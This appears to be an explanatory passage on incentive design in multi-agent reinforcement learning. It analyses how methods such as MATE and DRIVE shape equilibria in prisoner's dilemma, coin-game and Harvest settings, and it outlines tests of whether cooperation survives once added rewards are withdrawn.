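A bonus that is large enough at the start of training can become too small if the task's rewards grow. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, tested this with several methods in which agents reward or penalize each other. They used a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs T = 0, R = −1, P = −2 and S = −3, two versions of a coin-collecting game, and a 12-agent Harvest. They trained the agents using policy gradients with normalized returns, with 20 runs of 4,000 epochs for each method.

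In MATE, one of the methods, agents exchange tokens of fixed value x. In the one-shot dilemma, each agent receives R + 2x if both cooperate, while a lone cooperator receives S + x and a lone defector receives T − x. Cooperating is at least as good as defecting against a cooperator when x is at least (T − R)/3, and against a defector when x is at least P − S. Altmann and colleagues used x = 1, which only just meets the second condition. If all the task's rewards grow by the same factor, the one-shot pure-strategy equilibria change as follows.

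| Growth factor | Equilibria with a token of 1 |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | Both cooperate |
| Between 1 and 3 | Both cooperate, or both defect |
| Above 3 | Both defect |

In one test, the rewards grew steadily over training to five times their original size. MATE agents cooperated well when the rewards were constant, but they cooperated less well in this test in every game except Harvest. They also cooperated less well when the rewards shrank, although the payoff table predicts cooperation in that case. Altmann and colleagues note that shrinking rewards make a fixed incentive too strong relative to the task. The table also assumes that the agents always exchange tokens as intended, so the cause may lie in the exchange itself.

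Other methods were also sensitive to the size of the rewards. Inequity aversion with the 2018 weights didn't produce cooperation in the dilemma even with the original rewards. Without running totals, mutual cooperation is a one-shot equilibrium in that game only if the weight β is at least 1/3, and it was 0.05. The learned payments of Yang and colleagues worked with the original rewards, but they kept working after every change only in the four-agent coin game.

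Altmann and colleagues' own method, DRIVE, avoids a fixed incentive size by using differences between the agents' rewards. An agent that does at least as well as it expected sends its latest reward to its neighbors. Each neighbor replies with its own average reward minus the sender's reward. The sender adds the lowest reply it receives to its reward, and each neighbor subtracts the lowest reply it has sent from its own. Suppose a defector gets 0 by constantly exploiting a cooperator, whose reward averages −3. The cooperator replies with −3, so the defector's reward becomes −3 and the cooperator's becomes 0. This swaps the defector's payoff, T, with the exploited cooperator's payoff, S, so cooperating is always better and mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium.

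The proof holds only if the exploited agent's average has already fallen to S. If the two agents have cooperated until now, that average is close to −1, so a single defection earns about 0 − 1 = −1, the same as cooperating. The penalty becomes effective only as continued defections lower the average.

DRIVE maintained cooperation under all four patterns of reward change. In one pattern, rewards periodically came close to zero, and cooperation dipped and then recovered. Because the size of the rewards kept changing, Altmann and colleagues measured behavior: how often both agents cooperated, how many coins matched their collector's color, and how long the apples lasted. DRIVE changes the dilemma's set of equilibria, so its success isn't evidence about which equilibrium agents select in the original game.

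It also depends on agents following the protocol. In Altmann and colleagues' analysis, a defector that doesn't send its reward avoids the penalty and keeps T, while its partner gets S. They argue that such an agent loses the benefits of the exchange, but it still earns more than it would by cooperating with an unsuspecting partner. False replies can do more damage by penalizing agents that have done nothing wrong.

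### Withdrawing the reward

Cooperation can continue after the designer removes the added reward if it is an equilibrium of the original game. Otherwise, agents that keep learning should eventually abandon it.

Two Q-learners that consider only the current round show the difference. Suppose each receives a bonus of 2 for cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. With a cooperating partner, an agent's estimates settle at 5 for cooperating and 4 for defecting. After the bonus ends, the estimate for cooperating falls toward 3. At a learning rate of 0.01, it drops below 4 after 69 more rounds of cooperation, and the agent starts to defect. In a stag hunt with payoffs of 3, 4, 1 and −1, the estimate for hunting falls from 6 toward 4 after the same bonus ends, and stays above the 3 for foraging. The agents therefore keep hunting together, as long as exploration doesn't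 make either one hunt in fewer than about two-thirds of rounds.

In repeated games, cooperation may or may not last after a bonus for it ends. At γ = 0.9, cooperation between two Pavlov players can last if the temptation payoff is 4, since mutual Pavlov is an equilibrium even without the bonus. If the temptation payoff is 5, cooperation should erode. Turn-taking in the simplified energy market should similarly last if p is below γ and end otherwise. In the Escape Room, agents should stop pulling the lever once nobody rewards them for it.

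The evidence is indirect because none of these experiments switched the reward off and then continued training. The closest test is MATE with growing task rewards. Relative to those rewards, its token shrank from just large enough to a fifth of that size, and cooperation in the repeated dilemma declined. This fits the prediction, but cooperation also declined when the task's rewards shrank, so the token's relative size can't be the whole explanation.

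The energy market provides weaker evidence that cooperation can last. The bonus is zero when an agent is already responding optimally to the other's demand, so in the game where each agent has two appliances, the agents receive no bonus at the good equilibrium. They still reached it more often than agents trained without the bonus, but showing that they stay there would take longer runs.

To test directly whether cooperation lasts without the added reward, the designer could save the trained agents and continue training two copies of each group, one with the reward and one without. The test would have to run long enough for old estimates to fade, since cooperation in the example above lasted for 69 rounds after it had stopped being worthwhile. For agents with a critic, the designer should first retrain the critic on the original rewards while keeping the policies fixed. Otherwise, in the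 stag hunt example with γ = 0.9, the critic would still include the bonus and estimate a return of 60 instead of 40, so even a successful hunt would produce an error of 4 + 54 − 60 = −2. The average policy update would still favor hunting, but the extra noise could push the agents out of a good equilibrium. The designer could also reduce the added reward in steps to find out how much is needed to sustain cooperation.

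### Measuring the gain from deviating

A designer can check whether trained agents are at an equilibrium of the original game without withdrawing the reward:

1. Freeze the policies of all the agents and turn off learning and exploration.
2. Measure each agent's average return on the task's own reward.
3. Replace one agent with a new learner, and train it on that agent's task reward against the frozen others.
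4. Repeat the training from several starting points, including the agent's current policy, and choose the best result.
5. Measure the chosen policy in new episodes, and subtract the original agent's return.
6. Do the same for every agent, or for one agent in each role if some are interchangeable.

If the new learner earns clearly more than the agent it replaced, the joint policy isn't an equilibrium. If it doesn't, the joint policy may still not be an equilibrium, because the learner may have missed a better policy. For example, with two Pavlov players, a temptation payoff of 5 and γ = 0.9, an agent gains about 1.05 by defecting in every round, but a learner that finds only the single defection gains 0.2. The measured gain is therefore a lower bound on the largest possible gain, apart from sampling error. It needs to be measured on new episodes because the best of several training runs may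 have scored well partly by luck.

Repeating the measurement with the shaped reward helps to separate the effect on the equilibrium set from the effect on selection.

| Gain on the task's reward | Gain on the shaped reward | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| About zero | About zero | An equilibrium of both games, which the added reward may have helped the agents find |
| Positive | About zero | An equilibrium that the added reward created |
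| About zero | Positive | An equilibrium of the original game that the added reward removed |
| Positive | Positive | Not an equilibrium of either game |

A designer can test whether the added reward removed a bad equilibrium by taking agents trained without it and measuring how much any one of them could gain in shaped reward by changing its policy while the others keep theirs.

To confirm that Cleanup and Harvest are social dilemmas, Hughes and colleagues trained agents under rules that forced them to cooperate or defect. They then compared the average task rewards of cooperators and defectors for each number of cooperators in the group. This comparison estimates how much an agent gains by switching between these two kinds of policy, but a third kind might earn more. The partners also were not the inequity-averse agents whose cooperation is in question.

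Perera and colleagues' cost of cooperation is closer, since it compares an agent's actual cost with that of its best response on the original costs, but it holds the other agent's demand fixed. In the $500 example, the household that moves appears to lose $50, even if refusing to move would end the turn-taking and cost it more on later days. A learner trained over many days against the frozen partner would account for the partner's reaction.

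The new learner also has to observe enough to respond to its partners. If the partners remember earlier rounds, it may need the same history. A test against frozen partners doesn't measure what an agent can gain by influencing their learning. For example, the language-model shaper earned 3.96 per round in the original dilemma partly by changing what its partner learned between episodes. If agents will keep learning after deployment, the designer should also test them against a selfish learner without freezing them.
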